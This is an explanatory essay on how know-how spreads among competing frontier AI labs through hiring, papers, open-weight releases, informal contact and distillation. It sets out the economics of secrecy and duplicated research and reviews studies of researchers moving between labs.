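# How knowledge spreads among competing frontier AI labs

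## The labs, the knowledge they hold and the ways it gets out

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few such companies in the United States, and a larger number of close followers in China, compete to build the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. They say little in public about how their best models work, yet when one reaches a new level of performance, others often get there within months. This happens partly because every lab does its own research, and partly because of what economists call spillovers, the benefits one firm gets from another firm's research without paying for it.

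### The labs in late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Elon Musk's xAI (which some news reports now call SpaceXAI), Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own models. China has no comparably small group of leading labs. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Alibaba makes Qwen, and even Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026. Rankings change quickly, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 went from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

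The leading American labs mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers. Chinese labs more often release open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the data and code are public. This split lets researchers measure the capability lag, the time a follower takes to reach a performance level the leader has already reached. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between its release and the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December.

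These figures show when models reached a level of performance, not when labs learned how to achieve it. Raschka notes that a lab can keep a strong model private before anyone outside tests it. A follower can also match a leader's score without learning its method. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders suspect that open-weight developers train heavily on other models' outputs. If so, their methods are further behind than their scores.

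Still, the lag is short for companies with so much less to spend. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute (the calculation used to train, test or run models) in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company that stays within months of the leaders on that budget is either very efficient or getting outside help, and quite possibly both.

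### How labs build a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Building a model means finding good values for these numbers.

Most of a model's raw ability comes from pre-training. The lab collects trillions of words from the internet and other sources and trains the model to predict which fragment of text comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world but makes a poor assistant, because it only continues text.

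Post-training turns a pretrained model into something useful. Labs train the model further on smaller, carefully chosen sets of good answers. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. For a programming task, the check can simply be running the code. Reinforcement learning on long problems produced the reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, summarising an international scientific assessment, reports that improvements increasingly come from post-training.

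Labs test models to choose between methods, and outsiders test them to compare companies. For its index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on coding, science, office work and general knowledge. It bases 60% of the index on private questions or withheld answers so that developers can't simply train on the test.

Epoch AI reports that most of the labs' compute spending goes on the trial runs and research that come before a released model's final training run. A lab may try a method on a small model, check whether the gain holds at a larger size, and drop the method if it doesn't. Competitors therefore often gain the most from learning which experiments to skip.

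### Five things a rival might learn

The most obvious thing to take from a lab is a model's weights. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University research centre, said the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that whoever copies it gets the model's abilities without needing the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But the weights reveal only some of the methods used to produce them, and much stays hidden.

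An algorithmic insight is a method, expressible in words or equations, for getting more capability from the same compute. These insights add up quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others, according to Toner, fit in a single sentence. An insight's value has little to do with its size, so valuable ones can be hard to guard. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that ideas as important as the attention mechanism inside today's models could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

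Data recipes cover what text to collect, how to filter it, in what proportions to mix it, and which examples to commission from people or generate with other models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat data methods as algorithmic insights, but a data recipe spreads differently from other insights because it includes files as well as instructions. One person can tell another the mixing proportions, but a rival has to copy the curated examples or make its own.

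Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing. It is hard to write down and mostly moves with the people who have it. An engineer who has dealt with problems in several large training runs has a sense of which warning signs matter. A colleague can learn this much more easily by working beside her for a few months than by reading her notes.

The least tangible kind of knowledge is the fact that an approach works. Epoch AI compares it to the four-minute mile: once one lab succeeds, others know that the approach is worth pursuing. Its best example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of DeepMind presenting it, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. The academics had slightly more to go on than the fact that it worked, since they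 also knew the general outline of DeepMind's design, though not the specific architecture or training details. Reasoning models are another example. Buck and Anders estimate that OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for around ten months. Releasing o1 showed that the approach worked, and several labs followed within months.

A single discovery usually exists in more than one of these forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a training recipe that is in a company's code, its internal documents and its developers' memories, so a rival could get it by copying the code, reading the documents or asking the developers. But a recipe for a huge training run is of little use to a company without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

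### Five ways out

Knowledge leaves a lab when researchers change employers. It also spreads through papers and talks, openly released models, informal contact between people at different companies, and distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). In the strict sense of the term, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next fragment of text. In the looser, now more common sense, the student learns only from the teacher's text, which is typically all that a paying customer of a closed model can get. American companies accuse several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models in breach of the American companies' terms of service.

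| Channel | What it carries well | What it mostly leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers changing employer | Tacit knowledge, algorithmic insights, the outline of a data recipe, news of what worked and what failed | Weights and datasets, unless someone takes the files |
| Papers and talks | Algorithmic insights, evidence that an approach works | Tacit knowledge and whatever the authors hold back |
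| Open-weight models | Weights, and the design visible in them | Data recipes, tacit knowledge |
| Informal contact | Insights short enough to say aloud, the bare fact that an approach works | Anything that needs files or long practice |
| Distillation | Worked examples that replace part of a data recipe | The teacher's weights and the methods behind them |

Employees who move between companies carry the widest range of knowledge, and they move often. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the labs as hiring from one small pool of researchers while investing in each other and renting from the same cloud providers. Distillation transfers less than the public argument about it might suggest. Toner told the senators that it can speed up or replace some phases of training but can't be used to steal a whole model.

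Thieves can take anything in the table, including weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how the company develops its technology. But theft is a crime rather than a normal part of competition, and the five channels would keep working even if every lab had perfect security.

### From publishing to secrecy

Papers used to disclose far more. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, recalls that technology companies hired academics away from universities during the 2010s partly by promising that they could go on publishing. The most important paper to come out of that arrangement is *Attention Is All You Need*, which eight Google researchers published in June 2017. It introduced the transformer, a design that weighs the relations between all the words in a passage at once instead of following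 the older practice of processing text strictly in sequence. That suits chips built to do many calculations in parallel, so transformers kept improving as labs made them bigger. Google published the idea for anyone to use, and it is hard to think of a larger spillover in the industry's history. OpenAI used it, and Hemmadi (2024), in *Publish or profit*, traces the models behind ChatGPT directly to it.

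ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and showed how much money there was in selling models. Top AI companies then began asking staff to keep advances to themselves, and in some cases to stop publishing. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that "OpenAI is kind of the end of some open AI research." Companies still published papers, but the papers became less likely to explain how the most advanced models work. Anthropic, for instance, said in 2024 that it would keep publishing its safety research but withhold findings on capabilities.

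### Why secrets and not patents

A company can normally also profit from an invention by patenting it, which means publishing the details in return for a temporary right to stop others from using them. Patents suit AI labs badly. Sidney Wright, a law student, points out on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website that an application can take years, often longer than the technology stays commercially useful. Wright adds that much of what gives an AI company its edge, including training data, tuning methods and knowledge of what failed, can't be patented under current law.

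Patents on training methods can also be hard to enforce. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* observes that patents tend to suit inventions that others could work out by taking the product apart. Many training methods leave no such trace in the product, so a lab that patented one would be publishing instructions for its rivals with little hope of catching those who used them. US patents also require a human inventor, as the law blog Written Description (2025) notes, so they are a poor fit for anything a lab's own models discover unaided.

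The labs rely on trade secrets, which are valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection needs no application and has no expiry date, but it doesn't stop a rival from finding the same thing through its own research, or from reverse engineering it by studying a product the rival obtained fairly. No contract can prevent independent discovery, but labs use contracts to try to prevent reverse engineering. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) cites the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy on a clause that binds all ChatGPT users not to reverse engineer the system.

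### When repeating research is a waste

Rediscovery means finding through one's own research something another lab already knows, and secrecy makes it more likely. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), legal scholars once criticized trade secrets in general because firms that hide their work may duplicate each other's projects. *On closed-door AI safety research* applies the same reasoning to safety findings that labs keep to themselves. The prediction is plausible, but the repeated work isn't necessarily all wasted.

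Wasteful duplication is repeated research that adds neither a new result, nor a useful check, nor know-how worth its cost. RoseTTAFold repeated AlphaFold 2's feat but clearly wasn't waste by that standard, since it was a different system that, on Epoch AI's rough estimate, took about half the training compute. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" result is harder to judge. It showed that labs should train on more data for a given amount of compute rather than build ever larger models. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew this before DeepMind published, according to Buck and Anders, who don't say whether they had run their own experiments or heard about someone else's. If they had run their own, the industry paid for the same finding up to three times. Yet a company about to spend heavily on a training run has good reason to check such a rule on its own data and machines, and the staff who do this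 learn things that a paper wouldn't teach them.

Repeating another lab's dead end is more likely to be pure waste. A lab that gives up on an approach has no product to release and little reason to write a paper, so the next lab may spend just as much to fail in the same way.

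## What economic theory predicts about secrecy and repeated research

Discovering how to do something often costs much more than telling someone else how to do it. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) examined what this means for research spending in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He concluded that once a method exists, society does best if everyone who can use it gets it for the cost of passing it on, which may be close to nothing. But he also concluded that a company that expects to give its methods away has little reason to pay for finding them.

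This problem is especially acute for frontier labs because some of their most valuable methods can be explained in a few sentences. A leak saves competing labs the cost of repeating the experiments, but it also gives the lab that ran them less reason to fund new ones.

The lab could in principle sell the method, but Arrow pointed out that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Swapping favours partly avoids this problem. The economist Eric von Hippel documented engineers at rival American steelmakers informally trading know-how. Arrow thought legal protection could only partly stop information from spreading, because using information tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change firms.

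He concluded that private companies would do too little research, especially basic research, whose main use is in further research. He also argued that when nobody knows which approach will work, research should start with many approaches and drop the weaker ones as results come in. Each decision should draw on everything anyone has learned so far, and companies that keep their results from each other can't do that.

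### Why followers still do their own research

A rival may not be able to put a leaked idea straight to use, though Arrow is easily read as if it could. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm first needs the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They thought that firms get much of this ability, which they called absorptive capacity, as a by-product of their own research. A lab that has never run reinforcement learning at scale would struggle to use a rumour about how a competitor keeps its runs stable. Hiring the competitor's engineers helps, but they need time to learn their new employer's systems. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, partly because it can no longer tell which developments matter.

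If this is right, spillovers both weaken and strengthen the motive for research. A company loses something when rivals learn from its work, but the more there is to learn from rivals, the more it gains from being able to learn. Cohen and Levinthal tested this on 1,719 business units in American manufacturing, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of research managers. Spillovers discouraged research less in industries that relied more on basic than applied science, where Cohen and Levinthal assumed outside knowledge was harder to absorb. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending was higher where more knowledge spilled over, though that result fell just short of statistical significance under one of their methods.

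It is hard to say whether spillovers encourage or discourage research at AI labs. The field moves fast and much of its know-how is tacit, which should make a lab's own research more valuable as a way of learning from others. But the same study found that spillovers discouraged research more in industries where a few firms held most of the market, as they do in frontier AI.

The followers' use of compute is consistent with the theory. Like the leading labs, MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI infers from this that spillovers haven't replaced the need for experiments. But the pattern would be the same if very little leaked, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Epoch AI also repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1. If the report is true, Anthropic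 may have been that fast because of its absorptive capacity, or because it had already done most of the work.

### Spillovers against business stealing

One company's research can help another by giving it ideas, which economists call a spillover, or hurt it by taking its customers, which they call business stealing. If business stealing outweighed spillovers, companies might be doing more research than is best for society, because part of each company's return would be a rival's loss.

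Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close American firms were in technology and, separately, in the markets where they sold. This works because firms can be close in one respect and far apart in the other, for example when they use similar technology but sell to different customers. To estimate causal effects, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which shift research spending for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. They found that spillovers were much larger than the effect of rivalry, and that the return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

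The finding has held up in newer data. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen added fifteen years of data, up to 2015, and found spillovers about as large as in the mid-1980s. On their measure, the ratio of marginal social to private returns had risen from about 3 to about 4.

These are averages across American firms. Frontier labs are unusually close to each other in technology and sell unusually similar products, so a leaked method probably helps a rival more than usual and takes more customers from the lab that found it. We can't tell from the averages which effect is larger among labs. A high social return also doesn't mean that companies divide their research well. Society could gain from more AI research even if several labs are paying for the same experiment.

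Any single firm also gains fairly little from other firms' research. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. It doubts that spillovers of that size could make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute.

### Repeated effort in the idea production function

Growth economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s, called the idea production function:

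new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the amount of research effort, which for an AI lab would include experiment compute as well as researchers. A is the stock of ideas that already exist. The constant δ (delta) sets how productive research is overall. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

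Duplication lowers λ (lambda), the exponent on research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the number of new ideas each year. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies new ideas by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the extra researchers produce about 41% as much as the original ones. λ may be below 1 because some of the extra researchers find what others have already found, but also because the people a field hires last may be less able than those it hired first. An estimate of λ therefore isn't a direct measure of duplication.

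In this equation, secrecy can reduce the flow of new ideas in two ways. It lowers λ, because labs repeat more of each other's work. It also breaks the assumption that every researcher can build on all of A. Each lab can use only its own earlier results and whatever has reached it from outside, and when φ is positive, a smaller usable stock means fewer new ideas.

### Four labs and ten ideas

A small example can quantify the research wasted when labs keep their successes and failures secret. Suppose there are ten candidate ideas for improving a model and exactly one works. Four labs each test one idea per round, and every test is accurate. Each lab goes through the list in its own random order and never repeats its own tests.

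If nothing leaks, each lab has to find the working idea on its own. The idea is equally likely to be anywhere on a lab's list, so the average number of tests is (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5. Four labs need an average of 4 × 5.5 = 22 tests in total.

Now suppose that a success leaks at once, so that all four labs stop at the end of the round in which one of them finds the idea. After k rounds, the chance that a given lab has missed it is (10 − k)/10, and the chance that all four have missed it is that fraction to the fourth power. Another round takes place only if all four have missed it, so adding up these chances from k = 0 to k = 9 gives the average number of rounds:

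(10⁴ + 9⁴ + … + 1⁴) / 10⁴ = 25,333 / 10,000 ≈ 2.53

With four tests in each round, that makes about 10.1 tests.

Finally, suppose the labs share their failures too and divide the list. They test four ideas in the first round, another four in the second if they need to, and the last two in the third. The chances of success in those rounds are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Average rounds: (0.4 × 1) + (0.4 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.8

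Average tests: (0.4 × 4) + (0.4 × 8) + (0.2 × 10) = 6.8

| What the labs learn from each other | Average total tests | Average rounds to first discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 2.53 |
| Successes, at once | 10.1 | 2.53 |
| Successes and failures, with the work divided | 6.8 | 1.8 |

Going from complete secrecy to full cooperation saves 15.2 tests, and the leaked success alone saves 11.9 of them, or 78%. So in this model, leaks of successes remove most of the waste even if labs never share their failures. The other 3.3 tests are wasted partly because labs don't share failures and partly because they don't divide the work. If the labs announced their failures but still picked at random from the remaining ideas, they would need about 8.4 tests.

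Sharing failures speeds up the first discovery, while leaked successes only save work after someone has made it. A single lab would need 5.5 rounds on average to make the first discovery. Four secretive labs make it about 2.2 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.56 in the equation, and four cooperating labs make it about 3.1 times as fast, for a λ of 0.81. Even with cooperation, λ stays below 1 because labs testing in the same round can't use each other's results.

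Labs have a good reason to keep failures quiet. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms racing on a risky line of research that may be a dead end, with a safer but less valuable line to fall back on. Each firm can see its rival's successes but not its failures. A firm that hits the dead end says nothing and switches to the safer line, while its rival keeps spending on the risky one. Firms strictly prefer to hide the failure if the safer line has any value, and gain nothing by hiding it if that line is worthless. AI labs nearly always have something else to try, so they probably have the same incentive to hide failures.

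Akcigit and Liu also found that a firm may abandon a risky line of research that would have worked, a problem the ten-idea example leaves out. The firm may conclude that the line is hopeless because it has had no result and has seen none from its rival. In their model, only the less productive firm gives up too early. They suggest that a third party collect payments from the firms in advance and reward whoever reports a dead end.

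### When the assumptions change

Leaks are rarely instant. If news of the success takes one extra round to reach the other labs, the average rises from 10.1 tests to 12.9. It rises to 15.3 with a delay of two rounds and to 17.3 with three, when the leak saves fewer than five of the original 22 tests. The effect of a delay therefore depends on how many experiments a rival runs before the news arrives. A three-month delay matters more for a lab that tests an idea every week than for one whose tests each take three months.

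Leaks can also be vague. The example assumes that labs learn which idea worked, but a product release may show only that something did. That alone would save no tests in the example, since all four labs already know that one of the ten ideas works. In practice, labs often don't know whether any idea will work, so learning that one did helps, as it did with AlphaFold 2. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) quote an estimate from a history of the transistor that, by the end of 1947, perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built one just from knowing that it was possible. A hint that narrows the list also helps, since a lab with only three untested candidates left needs two tests on average.

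Noisy tests make some repetition worthwhile. Suppose a test of the working idea wrongly fails three times in ten, perhaps because of a bug or a trial model that was too small. If every lab drops an idea as soon as one lab reports a failure, the industry abandons the working idea 30% of the time. If four labs test it separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. It still makes sense to test fresh ideas first, because an idea that has failed once is only 0.3 times as likely to be the right one as an idea nobody has tried. But unlike in the version with perfect tests, sharing failures can lead every lab to drop the working idea, unless the labs also share enough detail for others to judge the quality of the test.

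Free-riding could eliminate the savings. Suppose successes leak immediately and one lab decides to test nothing. The other three find the idea after 3.03 rounds on average instead of 2.53, so the idle lab saves about two and a half tests and waits only half a round longer. Every lab has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody does any research, which is a simple case of Arrow's problem. This outcome is less likely among frontier labs because being first is worth money and because, if Cohen and Levinthal are right, a lab that stops experimenting will gradually lose the ability to use what leaks.

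### The case for searching in parallel

When the four labs test ideas in random order, they mostly test different ones in any given round. Real researchers read many of the same papers and often used to be colleagues, so they probably have similar hunches. If all four labs ranked the ten ideas identically, they would test the same idea in every round and would need 5.5 rounds and 22 tests on average. Leaked successes would save nothing, because all four would find the idea in the same round. If their hunches instead differed enough that no two labs picked the same idea, the average could fall to 6.8 tests, even if they shared no failures. Better hunches would cut the number of tests in every version, but wasted effort depends a great deal on how much the labs' hunches overlap.

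Dasgupta and Maskin start from the view that "parallelism need not imply waste". Nobody knows in advance which project will succeed, so society should generally want several under way and accept some duplicate discoveries. They worry that competing researchers will choose projects that are too similar.

A simple case shows why. Two labs compete for a prize and split it if both succeed. Each has a 50% chance of success. If they pursue the same approach and succeed or fail together, each expects a quarter of the prize. If one lab switches to an unrelated approach with the same odds, the chance that somebody solves the problem rises from 50% to 75%, and each lab expects 37.5% of the prize. The switch creates a gain worth 25% of the prize, but the lab that switched gets only half of it, or 12.5% of the prize. The other half goes to its rival, which now sometimes succeeds when the first lab fails.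 So if the unusual approach costs an extra 20% of the prize, the lab won't switch, even though switching would be worth it for society.

This result depends heavily on that extra cost. If unusual projects cost no more than popular ones, both labs would spread out. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) found that neither firms nor society wants correlated projects for their own sake. Unusual projects probably do cost AI labs more, since the labs' tools and staff are set up for current methods, but how much more is unknown.

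Later theory also suggests that competition can reduce duplication. In the model in *The road not taken*, stronger competition leads firms to develop a wider variety of projects and duplicate less. A merger also reduces duplication, but it reduces variety too. Having fewer labs might therefore avoid some repeated experiments but leave some approaches untried.

Secrecy can make research more varied. Mandler (2011) considers scientists who always choose the project with the highest expected value. They tend to pick slight variations on existing work over new lines of research that would eventually produce more, and less communication can reduce this problem. This is an argument against full openness, though it applies better to exploring new directions than to testing a known list of ideas.

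Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively concluded that competition produces too many duplicate discoveries. They also found that racing firms can spend too much on research, because each pays to improve its chance of beating the other, while society benefits equally whichever wins. Arrow had predicted too little research, and Dasgupta and Maskin left open whether firms do too much or too little overall. Economists have since studied how disclosure affects duplication in other industries, but failures are much harder to count than successes. As Dasgupta and Maskin point out, historians record cases where several teams made the same discovery but seldom record the teams that tried and failed, so the historical record probably understates duplication.

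## Employment records: researchers who move between labs

Labs rarely announce their failed experiments, but the researchers who ran them remember, and some later work for a competitor. A researcher who spent a year on a training method that didn't work can save a new employer much of that time in one conversation.

Employment records show who moved, when, and between which companies. They can't show what anyone said after arriving.

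### What a departing researcher may take

Someone who leaves a lab may lawfully use the skill and judgement she gained there, but she may not take files or pass on trade secrets, even from memory. For example, an engineer can use her sense of which warning signs matter in a large training run, but she can't share the exact settings that her old employer keeps secret. Memory of what failed is harder to classify. A detailed set of negative results can count as a trade secret, but a researcher who steers her new team away from a bad idea is mostly using her experience, and her old employer would have trouble detecting it, let alone proving it.

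Some employers use non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, bans these agreements. In many other places, a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job, even if nothing has leaked yet. A California court rejected that argument in 2002 because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes, as the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. To prove misappropriation in California, the owner of a secret has to show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly, not merely that they possess it.

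The ban probably does make people change jobs more often. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites earlier research that credits the ban with increasing job changes in California's computer industry and helping Silicon Valley to form.

British courts will enforce a non-compete if they consider it reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that London-based Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year and paying some of them while they waited. A year away has little effect on researchers' judgement, but their knowledge of their former lab's work becomes outdated and saves a competitor much less work.

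### AI hiring at listed companies, 2010 to 2022

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) has the broadest count of AI workers' moves between companies. Li, Zheng and colleagues started with about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, supplied by the data company Revelio Labs. They treated a job as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms, and they counted a move whenever someone left such a job for a different parent company. They used these moves to build a network for each year from 2010 to 2022, separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

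AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The top tenth of companies by number of hires made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other work, the top tenth's share was around 83% throughout, so the gap between AI and other hiring narrowed.

Past hiring also made future hiring slightly easier. Estimates by Li and colleagues imply that, in the United States, a company with twice as many past AI hires would attract about 2.06 times as many new ones (an exponent of 1.046), slightly more than in proportion. For other work, the figure was about 1.95 (an exponent of 0.965). The gap is small, but it could add up over many years.

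Yet the companies at the centre of the network changed more in AI than in other work. Li and colleagues ranked companies using PageRank, a formula that ranks a company highly if it attracts people from other highly ranked companies, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the companies in the AI core were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other work. Each year 3.6% of the companies outside the AI core moved into it, compared with 1.1% for other work.

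This suggests that AI experience was spreading beyond a fixed group of employers. Some of the changes in the rankings are probably noise, though, because far fewer people move between AI jobs than between other jobs, so a handful of hires can change a company's rank.

The study is a poor guide to frontier labs. It covers only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. The ten most central American companies in 2022 included Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but also Walmart and General Motors, which weren't training frontier models. The study doesn't count moves between the three markets, so it misses researchers who left a company in Paris for one in California. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, because Revelio's coverage of job changes gets worse after that.

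A bigger limitation is that the network counts researchers' moves without measuring the knowledge they bring. A researcher who arrives with a method worth millions of dollars counts the same as one whose new colleagues already know everything she does.

Li and colleagues found that when a company became more central by one standard deviation, its market value the following year was about 2.3% higher, after allowing for its workforce and assets. Companies that made unusually large jumps up the ranking gained about 10% in value relative to similar companies that didn't. Knowledge brought by the new staff might explain these gains. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a company with good prospects will attract both researchers and investors. They also found no equally clear effect on earnings.

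### How much a company gains from hiring

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the gain more directly. They used about 460 million Revelio job records from 2010 to 2023 to work out where 3,502 listed American companies had found their AI staff. They then gave each company a score, which is the average share of AI workers at the employers it had hired AI staff from, weighted by how many people each employer had supplied. Suppose a company hired three people from an employer where 10% of staff worked on AI, and one from an employer where 2% did. Its score would be:

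(3 × 10% + 1 × 2%) / 4 = 8%

They compared these scores with the companies' sales, after allowing for materials, capital and the size of each company's own AI and non-AI workforce. If AI investment spills over through hiring, companies with higher scores should sell more than their own resources would predict.

Companies with higher scores had slightly higher sales. Wang and colleagues put the effect at around 0.5%. Since they worked in logarithms, this means that doubling a company's score goes with sales about 0.35% higher (2^0.005 ≈ 1.0035). Earlier studies of ordinary IT staff had found effects of 2–3%.

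The total effect of AI hiring was smaller than that of IT hiring, but Wang and colleagues describe AI spillovers as two to three times larger because AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with about 2% for IT workers. Dividing each effect by the share of workers gives 2.5 for AI and between 1 and 1.5 for IT, so on these rounded figures the effect per worker is between 1.7 and 2.5 times as large for AI.

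Because companies choose whom they hire, a well-run company may both sell more and recruit from better places. Wang and colleagues therefore used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-competes. Those differences affect which workers can move, but they shouldn't otherwise affect the sales of the hiring company, which is often in another state. This test and a second one, based on hiring by the companies that supplied the staff, gave results in the same direction as the main result. The estimates were larger, but Wang and colleagues drew conclusions only from their direction.

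Wang and colleagues also report that the gains came mainly from hiring people whose old employers had flat hierarchies or did a lot of rapid experimentation. That sounds like an AI lab, but they measure flatness oddly, dividing the number of employees by the number of management levels. A company with 120,000 staff and 12 levels, the most they recognise, would score 10,000, while a start-up with 40 staff and four levels would score 10. The result may therefore mostly reflect that people from big companies bring more with them.

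In this study, private companies could be the source of new staff but not the employer that gained. Hiring from Google could benefit a lab like OpenAI by much more than 0.5%, because the work is so similar, or by less, because OpenAI already knows most of what Google knows. We can't determine which from either study.

### Moves among the frontier labs

Counts of moves between named labs are scarce. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment profiles, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. It also put two-year staff retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. If know-how moves with people, Anthropic gained more of it from these two rivals than it lost to them. But these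 ratios partly reflect how fast each company was hiring, and they count a new graduate the same as the head of a research team.

Meta spent the most conspicuously. In 2025 it reportedly offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million, according to Wang and colleagues, and it made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab. Besides any OpenAI secrets, Meta was paying for the researchers' future ideas and to keep the researchers away from its competitors. That October Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that hiring talented people isn't enough to make a company able to use their knowledge, which is close to Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity.

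Three of the field's best-known researchers announced moves within about a month in 2026. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 gives the dates in *三天内连失两位传奇* ("Two legends lost in three days"). On 19 May, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, announced that he was joining Anthropic's pre-training team. On 18 June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models and co-wrote the transformer paper, announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. The next day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) also reports the two departures from Google.

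These three researchers probably brought very different knowledge to their new labs. Shazeer had been running Gemini until he left, so he presumably knew what Google was trying, what it had dropped and what it planned to do next. Jumper is famous for predicting the shapes of proteins, and how much he knew about Google's language models isn't public. Karpathy is an exceptionally experienced engineer, but he came to Anthropic from his own education start-up and had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so he brought little recent knowledge of a rival.

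Researchers also leave to start their own labs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-3, and started the company in 2021. They brought a great deal of tacit knowledge with them, because the group included people who had already trained one of the most capable language models in the world and knew how to work together. xAI's founding team included people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google.

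Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. He co-founded Character.AI, and in 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back. His return gave Google whatever he had learned from running a popular chatbot. Less than two years later, he moved to OpenAI, taking his knowledge of Gemini with him.

钛媒体 argues that Google has become the main exporter of AI talent, and points to researchers who left for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI after Google merged its two main AI teams in April 2023. It doesn't say how many left, and one of its three leading examples, Karpathy, never worked at Google. SignalFire's ratio for DeepMind fits the argument, but it covers only moves to one other lab.

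### What companies sue over

A lawsuit over departing staff shows what a company fears losing, or at least what it thinks a court will protect. Such suits are biased evidence, because a company may sue partly to discourage other employees from leaving.

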